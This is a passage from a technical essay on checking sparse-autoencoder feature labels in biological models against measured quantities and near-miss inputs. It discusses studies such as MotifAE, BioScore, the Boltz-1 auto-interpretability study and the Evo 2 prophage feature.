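The best straight line has a total squared error of 29.1. The best step, between affinities of 1 and 3, has an error of 9.5, and a line in the logarithm of affinity has an error of 1.9. A Hill curve with a baseline of 0, a ceiling of 8, *K* = 3 and *n* = 1 has an error of only 0.1, although the analyst adjusted just two of its parameters, as many as for a line. If the next experiment tests a variant with an affinity of 20, the Hill curve predicts an activation of 7.0, the step 6.3 and the straight line 4.0.

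The range of inputs matters as much as their number. An analyst with only the three tightest binders would see activations of 6.0, 7.4 and 7.7 and might conclude that affinity hardly affects activation. An analyst with only the three weakest binders would find that a straight line fits very well.

The shape of the curve narrows down the six readings of the kinase label, provided that all the variants keep the histidine and the fold:

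| Shape | Counts against | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Affinity | Histidine, fold and family, along with pocket and competence if every variant binds ATP and is active |
| Step | Affinity, histidine, fold, family | Pocket (a step where binding stops) and competence (a step where phosphate transfer stops) |
| Gradual rise | Histidine, fold, pocket, competence | Affinity, and family if weak binders also resemble the family less |

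A gradual rise that levels off is also evidence against activation being proportional to affinity. But it doesn't prove that the feature tracks affinity. Mutations that weaken ATP binding often make the whole protein less stable, so the analyst should plot the activations against stability too.

Some features don't fit any of these shapes because they respond to only a limited range of a quantity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and plotted feature activations against the year mentioned in a text. The activations of single features rose and fell over part of the range, and some peaked every ten years because they followed the last digit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes language-model features that count characters in a line of text, one active from about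 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. If a feature's activations are 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 as a quantity goes from 1 to 5, the correlation is zero, even though the quantity completely determines the activation. The analyst should therefore include a hump-shaped curve among the candidates. If that curve fits best, the analyst should look for neighboring features that cover the rest of the range, because Bhalla and colleagues found that only the group as a whole represents the quantity.

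### What can distort the curve

Because activations have no unit, the baseline and ceiling of a Hill curve are meaningful only within one SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that halving a feature's activations and doubling the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This rescaling doesn't change *K* or *n*, because *K* has the unit of the measured quantity and *n* has no unit, so these are the parameters to compare between features or SAEs.

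The penalty on total activation that shrank the activations in the opening toy example can also change the shape of the curve. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that training with this penalty makes activations understate how strongly a feature is present. Subtracting 0.5 from the invented kinase activations would turn the two weakest, 0.3 and 0.6, into 0 and 0.1, and a smooth rise would begin to look like a threshold.

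The activation also grows with the overall size of the model's internal activity, because the encoder multiplies that activity by the feature's weights. If the internal activity is larger for tight binders, many features will rise with affinity whatever they represent. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained SAEs that learned how much to rely on size as opposed to direction, and no feature learned to depend on size by more than half. At equal reconstruction quality, these SAEs had many more features that matched recognizable concepts, though the advantage did not hold for every task or layer. With a standard SAE, plotting the size of the internal activity against the measured quantity is an easy first check.

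Under the top-k rule, a feature's activation depends partly on the scores of other features. Suppose a feature scores 3.0 on two residues before selection, and the SAE keeps 64 features per residue. If the 64th-highest score is 2.5 on the first residue and 3.2 on the second, the activations are 3.0 and 0, although the feature matches both residues equally well. A zero in the data may therefore mean only that many other features scored higher on that residue. The analyst can avoid this problem by fitting the curve to scores recorded before selection.

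A firing threshold discards the curve, and where it is set can affect which label looks right. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on HyenaDNA, a small model of the human genome. They counted a feature as on when its activation passed 0.15, and compared the features with single DNA letters and with known transcription factor binding sites on chromosome 14. One feature peaked consistently at the letter C. Precision was high for the features they present, but recall varied. They report results for no other threshold, so a reader can't tell whether low recall comes from the feature or from the threshold.

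The cutoff can change a feature's label. In another invented example, a feature exceeds 0.15 at 1,000 positions, of which 950 are the letter C and 100 lie in one factor's binding sites. It exceeds 0.6 at only 110 positions, of which 99 lie in those sites. At the lower cutoff, "cytosine" has a precision of 0.95 and "binding site" only 0.10. At the higher cutoff, "binding site" has a precision of 0.90, and the feature misses nearly every cytosine in the genome. An analyst who needs a threshold should report precision and recall at several. Setlur and colleagues tried a grid of thresholds for their yes-or-no annotations but kept the one with the best F1 score, which makes labels look better without showing how much they depend on the threshold.

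Pooling protein families causes the most serious distortion. Suppose a feature has activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three proteins from one family, whose melting temperatures are 50, 52 and 50 °C. On three proteins from a second family, its activations are 7, 8 and 9, and the melting temperatures are 70, 72 and 70 °C. The correlation over all six proteins is 0.96, but within each family it is zero. The feature distinguishes the two families but cannot help an engineer choose the more stable of two proteins in the same family.

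Setlur and colleagues sampled at most one protein from each cluster of sequences that were at least 30% identical. This keeps a large family from dominating the result, but a trend across the sampled proteins could still come entirely from differences between families. A better test uses several proteins per family and gives each family its own baseline, so that it measures only differences within families.

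### MotifAE and the best of many features

A relation between a feature and a quantity can be statistically significant but too weak to use. In one layer of ESM-2, Setlur and colleagues found that 93% of features were significantly associated with local backbone shape. But for 82% of those features, shape scored below 0.3 at predicting where the feature fired, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect prediction is 1.

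*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* compares activations with laboratory data on a large scale. MotifAE is an SAE with 40,960 features, trained on the last layer of a 650-million-parameter version of ESM2. Its training adds a smoothness penalty to the usual sparsity penalty. The smoothness penalty is low when at least one of the next three residues has activations similar to the current residue's. MotifAE's features therefore tend to stay active over a stretch of the chain, much as a functional motif spans a stretch of residues.

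The laboratory data came from deep mutational scanning, in which researchers replace the residues of a protein one at a time, usually with many different amino acids, and measure how well each variant works. The average effect at a residue shows how much the protein depends on it. The MotifAE study used 177 of these data sets, covering stability, activity, binding, expression and organism growth. Within each protein, it computed Spearman's rank correlation between a feature's activations and the importance of the residues. This correlation is 1 whenever ranking the residues by activation gives the same order as ranking them by importance, so it tests whether activation rises with importance but not the shape of the relationship. For the invented kinase data, it is 1, while Pearson's *r* is 0.71.

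For each data set, they then took the feature with the highest correlation. The median of these correlations was 0.41 for MotifAE and 0.33 for a standard SAE trained without the smoothness penalty, and MotifAE did better on 80% of the data sets. The gap was widest for stability (0.38 against 0.21), followed by activity (0.52 against 0.40) and growth (0.45 against 0.36).

The best of many correlations will be well above zero even if no feature has anything to do with the measurements. For a protein with *n* measured residues and *m* unrelated candidate features, the expected best correlation is roughly

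$$r_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{E_m}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where *E*ₘ is the average of the largest of *m* random draws from a standard normal distribution. With all 40,960 features as candidates, *E*ₘ is about 4.2, and a protein of 100 residues would give a chance correlation of 0.42. The whole result could then be luck.

But few features are active on any one protein. MotifAE's developers considered only features active on at least 30% of a protein's residues, and on average about 46 features are active per residue. A protein of 100 residues therefore has about 4,600 activations. Each candidate accounts for at least 30 of them, so there can be at most about 153 candidates. This lowers *E*ₘ to 2.65 and the chance correlation to 0.27. The chance correlation would be 0.38 for a protein of 50 residues and 0.19 for one of 200. The true number of candidates is probably much lower. With 20 candidates,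 the chance correlation for 100 residues would be 0.19.

This estimate is rough because *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) derives the distribution of the largest chance correlation for independent normal variables, and activations are neither normal nor independent. Similarity among candidates lowers the expected chance correlation because there are effectively fewer candidates. Similarity among neighboring residues raises it. If 100 residues carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the chance correlation with 153 candidates rises back to 0.38. A median of 0.41 probably contains a real signal, but a large part of it may come from selecting the candidate with the highest correlation.

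The comparison with the standard SAE is also hard to interpret. MotifAE's smoothness penalty spreads activations over longer stretches, so more of its features are likely to pass the 30% rule, which gives it more candidates for the best feature. The comparison leaves out three proteins because no standard SAE feature passed the rule for them. In a protein of 100 residues, the best of 50 unrelated features scores about 0.11 higher on average than the best of 5, more than the reported gap of 0.08. The methods section describes no separation between the data used to choose the best feature and the data used to score it. The simplest remedy would be to choose a feature on some proteins and score it on others.

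One feature, f8824, comes close to passing such a test. By itself it reached a median correlation of 0.36, slightly higher than the standard SAE achieved when its best feature was chosen separately for each data set. The developers singled out f8824 afterward, but chance can't explain a median this high. Even if f8824 qualified on only 20 proteins of 100 residues each, the best of 40,960 unrelated features would reach a median of only about 0.12 by chance.

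It is still unclear what f8824 responds to. It could track residues that are buried in the protein's core or conserved by evolution, since mutations at both kinds of position tend to do damage. Simple conservation scores predicted the importance of residues at least as well as the best single MotifAE feature. A more specific label would require evidence that f8824 predicts importance among residues that are equally conserved and equally buried.

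A different MotifAE experiment did use separate data for selection and testing. It used 285 small protein domains to select features that help predict the effect of mutations on stability, and kept 127 domains for testing, none more than 30% identical to the first group. Rebuilding the model's activity from the 1,404 selected features raised the median correlation between predicted and measured effects from about 0.44 to 0.61, in both the training and test domains. This is strong evidence that the selected features together carry information about stability, but it doesn't show how the measured effects vary with the activation strength of any single feature.

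### Melting temperatures of nanobodies

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* relates feature activations to the temperature at which a nanobody (a small antibody) unfolds, known as its melting temperature. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga fine-tuned the smallest ESM-2 model on 522 nanobodies with known melting temperatures, used 95 more to choose settings, and tested it on 147. They then trained an SAE with 10,240 features on the tuned model's activity for 100,000 other nanobodies. A linear model that used each feature's average activation over the chain ranked the test nanobodies by melting temperature with a Spearman correlation of 0.787. Using the tuned model's own activity gave 0.780, so the SAE kept practically all the information useful for this ranking.

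The evidence for single features is weaker. The researchers plotted melting temperature against the activation of the features with the largest positive and negative weights, and they call both correlations good but give no coefficient in the text. They found no clear correlation for the corresponding features of the model before fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning created the relation. The relation is useful for prediction, but it is poor evidence that a protein model learns heat stability without fine-tuning.

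The top positive feature also has an obvious alternative interpretation, because it responds strongly to a glutamate at one of four positions where nanobodies differ from ordinary antibodies. A feature that detects stable nanobodies and one that detects this glutamate could produce much the same plot, particularly since averaging over the chain turns a response at a single residue into a small number that varies with the length of the protein. Replacing the glutamate and measuring the melting temperature again would help distinguish the two interpretations.

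The researchers tested nine mutations by physical simulation, not in the laboratory. The simulated change was in the direction the linear model predicted in eight cases. The simulation and the model also ranked the mutations fairly similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82 across the published values, but the sizes of the changes did not match. Removing a cysteine that forms a stabilizing bond reduced stability by 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the simulation, and the linear model predicted a drop of 17.6 °C. Another mutation reduced stability more, by 2.1 kilocalories per mole, but the predicted drop was only 0.75 °C. An engineer could reasonably use these predictions to decide which mutations to try first, but not to judge whether a nanobody will survive at a given temperature.

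### Tissue images and gene expression

Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, made a similar comparison for tissue. Their benchmark, BioScore, uses 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, cut into 112,056 image patches. A laboratory method had recorded the positions of individual RNA molecules in the same sections, so the researchers could measure how active the marker genes of 52 cell identities (three genes for plasma cells, for example) were in each patch. The score for an identity is the average of log₂(observed count / expected count) over its marker genes, with small corrections and a floor at zero, so a score of 2 means a fourfold excess. Neither the image models nor the SAEs had access to the gene data.

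The researchers trained SAEs on 8 pathology models and 3 models of ordinary photographs. A model with more features has more chances to match an identity, so they clustered every dictionary into 3,000 groups. For each identity, they picked the group with the highest score. The score is the Pearson correlation between the identity and the group's share of the patch's total activation, minus a penalty if the group also followed other identities more closely than it should.

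The penalty deserves wider use because it directly tests whether a group also tracks a rival quantity. Suppose T cells and B cells often occur together, with a correlation of 0.6, and a group has a correlation of 0.5 with T cells. If the group tracks only T cells, its correlation with B cells should be about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A measured correlation of 0.45 would exceed this by 0.15, which is evidence that the group also responds to B cells. BioScore combines the excesses over all other identities and subtracts three times the result. Adding the penalty raised the number of distinct groups assigned to the 52 identities from 34–43 to 46–51, depending on the model.

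Every pathology model scored higher (0.299 to 0.371) than every photograph model (0.214 to 0.232). Vilars and colleagues also chose and scored the groups on the same patches, but luck matters much less here than in MotifAE. A section has about 4,000 patches, so the best of 3,000 unrelated groups would reach a correlation of only about 0.06 by chance, or somewhat more because neighboring patches are similar. Using single features instead of groups changed no model's score by more than 0.008.

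The results for individual identities show that a pooled correlation can hide large differences. For the hormone-producing islet cells of the pancreas, the matched group in the pathology model CHIEF had an average correlation of 0.30 over all the relevant sections. On one pancreas section the correlation was −0.27, because the group was active across much of the tissue. The matched group in another model, Virchow, reached 0.71 overall and 0.67 on that section, so "islet cell" is a much safer label for it. For T cells, the photograph models did about as well as the pathology models. A group that responds to clusters of small, dark nuclei could probably reach a similar correlation without distinguishing T cells from other immune cells.

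The type of correlation also affects which group gets the label. Pearson's correlation favored groups that are active where an identity is concentrated, while Spearman's favored groups that are mildly active over much of the tissue. The typical matched group was active on 1.7% of patches with Pearson's and 5.1% with Spearman's. Vilars and colleagues preferred Pearson's for this reason, which is sensible for finding cells. However, neither correlation gives the form of the relation between activation and gene scores. Each unit of the gene scores is a doubling, so plotting a group's activation against them within each section would show whether activation keeps rising from a twofold to an eightfold excess of the marker genes or has already leveled off.

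## Testing a feature on near-miss inputs

A dose-response curve mostly covers inputs in the labeled class, because those are the inputs with a measured quantity, so it gives little information about inputs that only resemble the class. A near-miss input shares most properties of the labeled class but lacks the one the label names, so a feature that fires on it is responding to something other than the named property.

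### Building near misses

The analyst lists the properties that the strongest examples share, then finds or makes inputs that lack one of them but keep as many of the others as possible. Suppose a feature is labeled "zinc-binding cysteine", and its strongest examples are all zinc fingers that bind DNA. In each example, the feature activates on a cysteine, another cysteine sits three positions along the chain, and both help hold a zinc ion. If the label is correct, the feature should not activate on an input without zinc, but it should activate on one that has zinc and doesn't bind DNA.

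| Input | Keeps | Lacks | Expected if the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioredoxin, a small enzyme | Two cysteines three positions apart | A metal ion | Silent |
| Rubredoxin, an electron carrier | Four cysteines that hold a metal ion | Zinc (the metal is iron) | Silent |
| Zinc finger with one cysteine changed to serine | Almost the whole sequence | Zinc, if the site can no longer hold it | Silent |
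| Zinc finger with its residues in random order | The number of residues of each type | Order, fold and zinc | Silent |
| Alcohol dehydrogenase, a larger enzyme | Four cysteines that hold zinc | DNA binding | Fires |

Thioredoxin and rubredoxin are naturally occurring near misses, so they resemble the proteins the model saw in training. But thioredoxin also differs from a zinc finger in fold, function and ancestry, so if the feature doesn't fire on it, the missing zinc may not be the reason. If the feature does fire on thioredoxin's cysteines, the result is more informative, because the feature then cannot require zinc.

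A single-residue edit leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged, so any change in activation comes from that edit. The analyst should edit the partner cysteine, not the one on which the feature fires, because any cysteine feature would stop firing if its own cysteine were replaced. Edits to other conserved residues nearby serve as a control. If the feature keeps firing on a protein that can no longer hold zinc, it probably tracks the zinc-finger family or fold, which can still be inferred from the rest of the sequence.

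A composition-preserving shuffle randomizes the order of a sequence's residues or DNA letters but keeps the number of each. It is the easiest near miss to make but the least demanding test, because almost every label implies that the feature should not activate on a scrambled sequence. Lindsey and colleagues shuffled the DNA fragments they used to test classifiers for viral and bacterial DNA. The Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, fell to between 0 and 0.13, so letter composition explains little of the classifiers' success. But the shuffle destroys both genes and three-letter codons, so it can't show which of these the classifiers rely on.

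A closer near miss moves one element and leaves everything else in place. Cheng and Zhang (2026) did this in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* with bacterial promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. A promoter with a damaged core motif can still work if it has a stretch rich in the letters A and T and a short extension of the motif, both in the right positions. Five DNA models assigned a probability to each sequence. The best, HyenaDNA, gave a higher probability to the promoter repaired this way than to the damaged one in 63% of pairs, which could mean it had learned something about the repair. But when the repaired promoter was compared with one that had the same letters but the AT-rich stretch in the wrong place, none of the five models did better than chance (40–52%).

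Probability rose with AT content almost regardless of position in the three models for which Cheng and Zhang varied AT content directly, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. The test was solvable, since a simple scoring rule with about 100 parameters that was given the correct positions got 98% of the pairs right. The experiment measured whole-sequence probabilities on fragments of only 100 letters, and an individual feature could still distinguish the two arrangements. An analyst could check this by running the same sequences through an SAE.

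The SAE can also supply near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests descriptions of language-model features on texts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires. A description that is too broad will wrongly predict that the feature fires on many of these texts. But these texts test only the description, because they were chosen for the feature being inactive. To test the feature, the analyst has to choose inputs by whether they have the labeled property, before looking at the activations.

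A feature's label determines which changes to the input should leave it active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that a feature for a grammatical pattern should keep tracking the pattern when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not. Similarly, if a histidine replaces a cysteine and still binds the zinc, a "zinc site" feature should stay active there, but a "cysteine" feature should not.

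### Rare properties and false positives

Near misses matter most when the labeled property is rare. Suppose a feature fires on 95% of the inputs that have the property and on 1% of those that don't, and that one input in 1,000 has it. Among a million inputs, 1,000 have the property, and the feature fires on 950 of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 inputs. Only 950 of the 10,940 firings, or about 9%, are correct. In general,

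$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where *r* is the recall, *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of inputs without the property on which the feature fires) and *p* is the share of inputs with the property.

Despite the 87-fold enrichment of the feature in this example, a biochemist who tested ten of the proteins it fires on would expect only about one to have the property. Whether that is enough depends on the cost of the test. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half of the firings to be correct.

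Random inputs are an inefficient way to check a rate that low. If the feature never fired on 1,000 random inputs without the property, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. The analyst would need about 3,200 such inputs with no firings to lower that limit to 0.095%.

False positives also tend to cluster among near misses. Suppose near misses make up 1% of inputs without the property, and the feature fires on all of them but on none of the other inputs without it. Its false-positive rate is then 1%, as in the example. A random sample of 100 inputs without the property has a 37% chance of containing no near misses, in which case the test would show no false positives. A test on 20 near misses would expose the problem, because the feature would fire on all 20.

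Near misses are overrepresented in the test, so the analyst has to weight the feature's firing rate on them by how common they are when calculating *f*. If near misses made up 1% of inputs without the property, and the feature fired on 30% of them and on no other input without the property, *f* would be 0.3%, and about 24% of the feature's firings would be correct.

### Checking descriptions against annotations

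Protein databases contain many natural near misses. For example, most cysteines don't bind zinc, so an analyst can compare the cysteines on which a feature fires with the rest. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook used this comparison to check descriptions of features in Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2.

The SAE had 2,048 features and was trained on the middle layer of the network's 48-layer main block. Jedryszek and Crook ran it on 196,175 residues from Swiss-Prot proteins and counted a feature as firing when its activation reached 60% of its maximum. They then ran an intruder test on 141 of the less frequently active features. In each trial, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to pick the odd one out from four stretches of protein on which the feature fired and one on which a different feature did, with the relevant residues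 highlighted. Seventeen features passed, meaning the judge was right at least half the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

In a separate step, the same language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. Jedryszek and Crook split each description into a residue claim and a context claim. For "zinc coordination (His/Cys ligands)", the residue claim is that the feature fires on histidines and cysteines, and the context claim is that those residues bind zinc. They matched each claim to an annotation category before computing any enrichment, so they could not choose the category that gave the best result.

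A claim counted as holding if the whole 95% confidence interval for the enrichment was above 1. All 17 residue claims held, with enrichments of 6 to 85. This is unsurprising because the model could see the highlighted residues when it wrote the descriptions. All but one of the descriptions also named a context, and 11 of these 16 context claims held when the background consisted only of residues of the named type.

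| Description | Context enrichment among residues of the same type (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catalytic histidine of the HRD motif | 114 (68–178) | Holds |
| Lysine or arginine at a binding or active site | 20.3 (12.8–29.6) | Holds |
| Histidine or cysteine that holds zinc | 13.0 (9.2–18.1) | Holds |
| Isolated cysteine | 1.28 (1.21–1.35) | Holds |
| Glycine in linkers and loops | 1.13 (1.07–1.19) | Holds |
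| Glutamate at the start of a helix | 1.95 (0.70–3.47) | Fails |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | Fails |

Enrichment depends heavily on the choice of background. For the "isolated cysteine" feature, it would be 68.5 against all residues, nearly all of it because the feature fires on cysteines, but it is 1.28 against other cysteines. The proline feature fires on 86.5% of all prolines in the data, so "structural boundaries" can explain very little of its firing beyond the presence of proline. The claim that it responds to structural boundaries had passed the test against all residues and failed only against other prolines.

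Some of these results are weaker than "holds" and "fails" suggest. About 68% of the glycine feature's firings are in loops, but so are about 60% of all glycines, so "glycine" is nearly as good a label. The glutamate claim had a higher enrichment than the glycine claim but failed because only seven firings fell in the named context. A tyrosine claim rested on only four such firings. Both claims are effectively untested, whereas the data clearly contradict the proline context claim.

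The descriptions were also not entirely independent of the annotations, because the language model saw Swiss-Prot entries for the examples it described. When Jedryszek and Crook removed those proteins and repeated the checks, no result changed.

The intruder test was much less demanding than the annotation checks. A rule based only on the types of the highlighted residues found the intruder in 36.3% of 5,640 trials, slightly more often than the judge did (34.3%). Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 would also have passed with the rule. In 150 trials, the intruder was a near miss because its most common highlighted residue was the same as in the genuine examples. The judge found only 15.3% of these intruders, no better than guessing.

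The judge had instructions to start with the simplest explanation, the literal residue type, which probably made the problem worse. A judge with different instructions might detect more of the context. Jedryszek and Crook sensibly recommend intruders with the same residue type for testing claims about structure or function.

### The histidine feature

The histidine feature has the highest enrichment in the study, 114-fold, yet it fired on only 9 of the 23 HRD motifs in the data. The published precision and recall values imply that it fired 17 times, always on a histidine, so eight firings were outside the motif. Its precision for the motif is therefore 53% and its recall 39%. The enrichment is high because only 23 of the about 4,900 histidines in the data are in HRD motifs.

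The two numbers rule out two simple labels. "Histidine" is wrong because the feature is inactive on more than 99% of histidines, and "histidine followed by arginine and aspartate, in any protein" is wrong because the feature is inactive on 14 of the 23.

The label "the catalytic histidine of kinases" is still consistent with these results. The study found the motif by searching for its three letters, and a random arrangement of the same residues would contain about 15 copies by chance. Histidine makes up 2.5% of the data, and arginine and aspartate typically make up about 5.5% each. Real proteins are not random, but many of the 14 missed motifs could easily lie outside kinases. If the nine detected motifs are all in kinases, the feature's recall on kinases could be anywhere from 39% to 100%.

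This reading leaves the eight other firings unexplained. They could be on kinase-related enzymes with a different residue in place of the arginine, or they could be errors. The feature might also respond to the catalytic histidine only in certain families of kinases, or only in active kinases. Ordinary active kinases fit most of the six kinase readings described earlier, so nine such kinases cannot distinguish between those readings.

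A lower firing threshold would not make the broader label accurate. At 30% of the maximum activation, the feature fires on about 4% of histidines, or roughly 200. At most 23 of those can be in HRD motifs, so precision would be 12% at best.

None of the surviving readings has passed a test on entirely new proteins. The language model that described the feature was given proteins in which the aspartate next to the histidine was annotated as the kinase's active site. Removing just those proteins did not change the result. But when Jedryszek and Crook removed every protein that had supplied an example to the pool, the feature fired only twice, neither time on an HRD motif. Two firings are far too few to refute the description.

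The study used only natural sequences, so an obvious next step is to test edited ones. An analyst could replace the arginine or the aspartate of the HRD motif in the nine kinases and insert the intact motif into unrelated proteins. If the feature still fired on the edited kinases but not on the unrelated proteins, it would depend more on the surrounding kinase than on the motif. Boltz-1 can also take an alignment of related sequences as input, so the analyst would have to edit the alignment too. Otherwise, the model would still receive the original residues.

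### Graded and context-restricted features

Jedryszek and Crook found that the 17 features fell into two groups. For each feature, they took the residue type on which it fired most often and calculated the correlation between that residue's presence and the feature's activation over the whole data set. Seven features were graded, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.98. They fired strongly on their residue in some contexts and weakly on many of its other occurrences. The other ten were context-restricted, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.18. Even at 30% of their maximum activation, they fired on at most 18% of the occurrences of their residue.

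Claims about context held for nine of the ten context-restricted features but for only two of the six graded features with a testable context. All five features linked to functional sites (three for zinc, one for a lysine at binding sites, and one for the HRD histidine) were context-restricted. The residue type alone is therefore often the better label for a graded feature, and any context the description adds is doubtful.

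Weak activations mean different things in graded and context-restricted features. At a threshold of 15% of its maximum activation, a graded leucine feature fired on half of all leucines, and 67% of its firings were on leucine. A context-restricted glutamine feature also fired on half of all glutamines at that threshold, but only 8% of its firings were on glutamine. The label "glutamine runs in disordered regions" fits this feature's strong activations but gives almost no information about its weak ones.

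The usual scoring method can fail to expose a label that leaves out the context. Suppose a judge predicts that a feature will fire on every occurrence of its residue and nowhere else. On random stretches of protein, this prediction had a median correlation of 0.08 with the activations of the context-restricted features. On a mixture of five top examples and five random stretches, the median rose to 0.47, because the top examples contain few occurrences of the residue where the feature doesn't fire. Those occurrences are the near misses, and a scoring method has to include enough of them to show that the label is incomplete.

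The two groups also differed in how well they recurred across random seeds. Jedryszek and Crook matched each feature to its closest counterparts in two other SAEs and called it stable if the average cosine similarity was at least 0.5. Of the 141 features, 17 were stable, and nine of those passed the intruder test (53%), compared with eight of the 124 unstable ones (6.5%). Examining only stable features would therefore have raised the pass rate, but it would have kept six of the seven graded features and only three of the ten context-restricted ones. It would have discarded the HRD histidine feature and all three zinc features.

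One possible explanation is that the other SAEs represent the same functional sites with different combinations of features, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable features in GPT-2. Jedryszek and Crook tested this by comparing groups of features that fire together. Across seeds, the groups around the HRD histidine feature and four zinc features (including one that narrowly failed the intruder test) had an overlap of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for groups around simple amino acid features, where 1 means identical. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive because the test covered only five features and one way of forming groups.

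A much simpler filter, which requires no additional SAEs, worked better. Jedryszek and Crook selected features with at least half of their firings on a single residue type. This gave 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed and four of the five linked to functional sites. Some of the filter's advantage comes from the judge's bias toward residue type, and the researchers thought of the filter after seeing the results on the same features. Still, discarding every unstable feature would be a mistake for anyone looking for functional sites.

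### The prophage feature of Evo 2

A DNA feature provides a larger test on natural near misses. In February 2025, Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* originally claimed that the model had learned to identify prophages. Goodfire and the Arc Institute, the nonprofit that led the development of Evo 2, had trained an SAE on layer 26 of the model, using equal amounts of DNA from prokaryotes, such as bacteria, and from organisms with a cell nucleus. The announcement showed the feature's activations alongside existing annotations of bacterial genomes. Lindsey and colleagues identify the feature as f/19746 and describe the claim as covering prophages across prokaryotes.

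Goodfire scored features against known concepts with the same domain-based F1 that Simon and Zou used for proteins, so a feature can score high even if it fires only on a single gene typical of prophages.

*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) reports that the SAE has 32,768 features, and used it to look for features linked to other kinds of DNA of biosecurity interest. It selected and displayed its features on the same data, and rightly calls them candidate associations. The prophage feature has since had a much harder test.

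The 80 genomes on which Lindsey and colleagues ran f/19746 in the LAMBDA benchmark came from 47 species and contained 386 verified prophages. The researchers scored the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct positive and negative calls, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of incorrect ones. Calling everything bacterial in a mostly bacterial genome would score high on accuracy but not on this coefficient.

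The feature had an average MCC of 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that Lindsey and colleagues trained on Evo 2's internal activity and 0.794 for geNomad, the best conventional tool. A score of 0.636 is strong for a single feature from an SAE trained without prophage annotations. But the average doesn't show that, as described earlier, the feature fired cleanly on some genomes and noisily on others.

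The MCC also depends on how the feature's signal is processed. Before scoring, Lindsey and colleagues rescaled the signal within each genome, smoothed it, merged nearby regions and dropped short ones. For the classifier, this processing raised the MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. They searched for the best settings for each model, and the methods section doesn't mention using separate genomes for that search, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. A researcher with only a short piece of DNA from an unknown bacterium can't rescale the signal across the whole genome, and will probably get worse results.

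Rarity and near misses both reduce the share of the classifier's positive calls that are correct. The classifier had a recall of 97% on a set of purely viral fragments and a false-positive rate of 4.4% on a separate set of purely bacterial ones, so about 96% of its positive calls would be correct in an equal mixture of the two. If prophages made up only 4% of a genome, their rarity alone would lower that figure to 48%. Whole genomes contain harder material, and there the unprocessed error rates were worse, with a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 12.5%. At the same 4% prevalence, only 20% of positive calls would be correct.

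Much of that material consists of other mobile genetic elements, which are near misses for a prophage. An integrative conjugative element inserts itself into a chromosome, as a prophage does, but it spreads between bacteria through direct contact and does not build virus particles. A genomic island is a block of genes that came from another organism. A degraded prophage has lost some of its genes. These elements often share insertion genes with prophages, and many differ from the surrounding genome in base composition. A feature could therefore find most prophages by responding to insertion genes or to unusual base composition.

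Three kinds of input would distinguish between four readings of the label. For the third, the analyst would place the genome of a lytic phage in the middle of bacterial DNA. A lytic phage is a virus that kills its host without inserting its DNA into the host's chromosome, and it normally lacks the genes to do so.

| Reading of "prophage" | Integrative conjugative element | Genomic island without insertion genes | Lytic phage placed in bacterial DNA |
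|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prophage | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Genes for the virus particle | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Genes for insertion | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| DNA with a foreign composition | Fires | Fires | Fires |

Lindsey and colleagues have not run this test on f/19746, though they call for systematic comparisons with collections of mobile elements. They did examine 305 candidate regions outside the annotated prophages, each supported by at least two of seventeen models. These regions came from the models' pooled predictions, so they don't show where f/19746 fires. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed the regions manually and classified 22 as likely phages and 92 as possible phages. The other 191 had only a weak phage signal, were genomic islands or conjugative elements, or were unlikely to be phages. The candidates show which near misses DNA models commonly misclassify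 as prophages. They also show that the annotations are incomplete, so some apparent false positives, including some of the feature's, may be real prophages.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons for the uneven performance. Evo 2's training data may include too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or the model may spread information about prophages over several features. Running the classifier and the feature on the same genomes could help distinguish these explanations. If the classifier succeeds where the feature fails, the model has the information and the single feature doesn't capture all of it.

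### Searching for counterexamples

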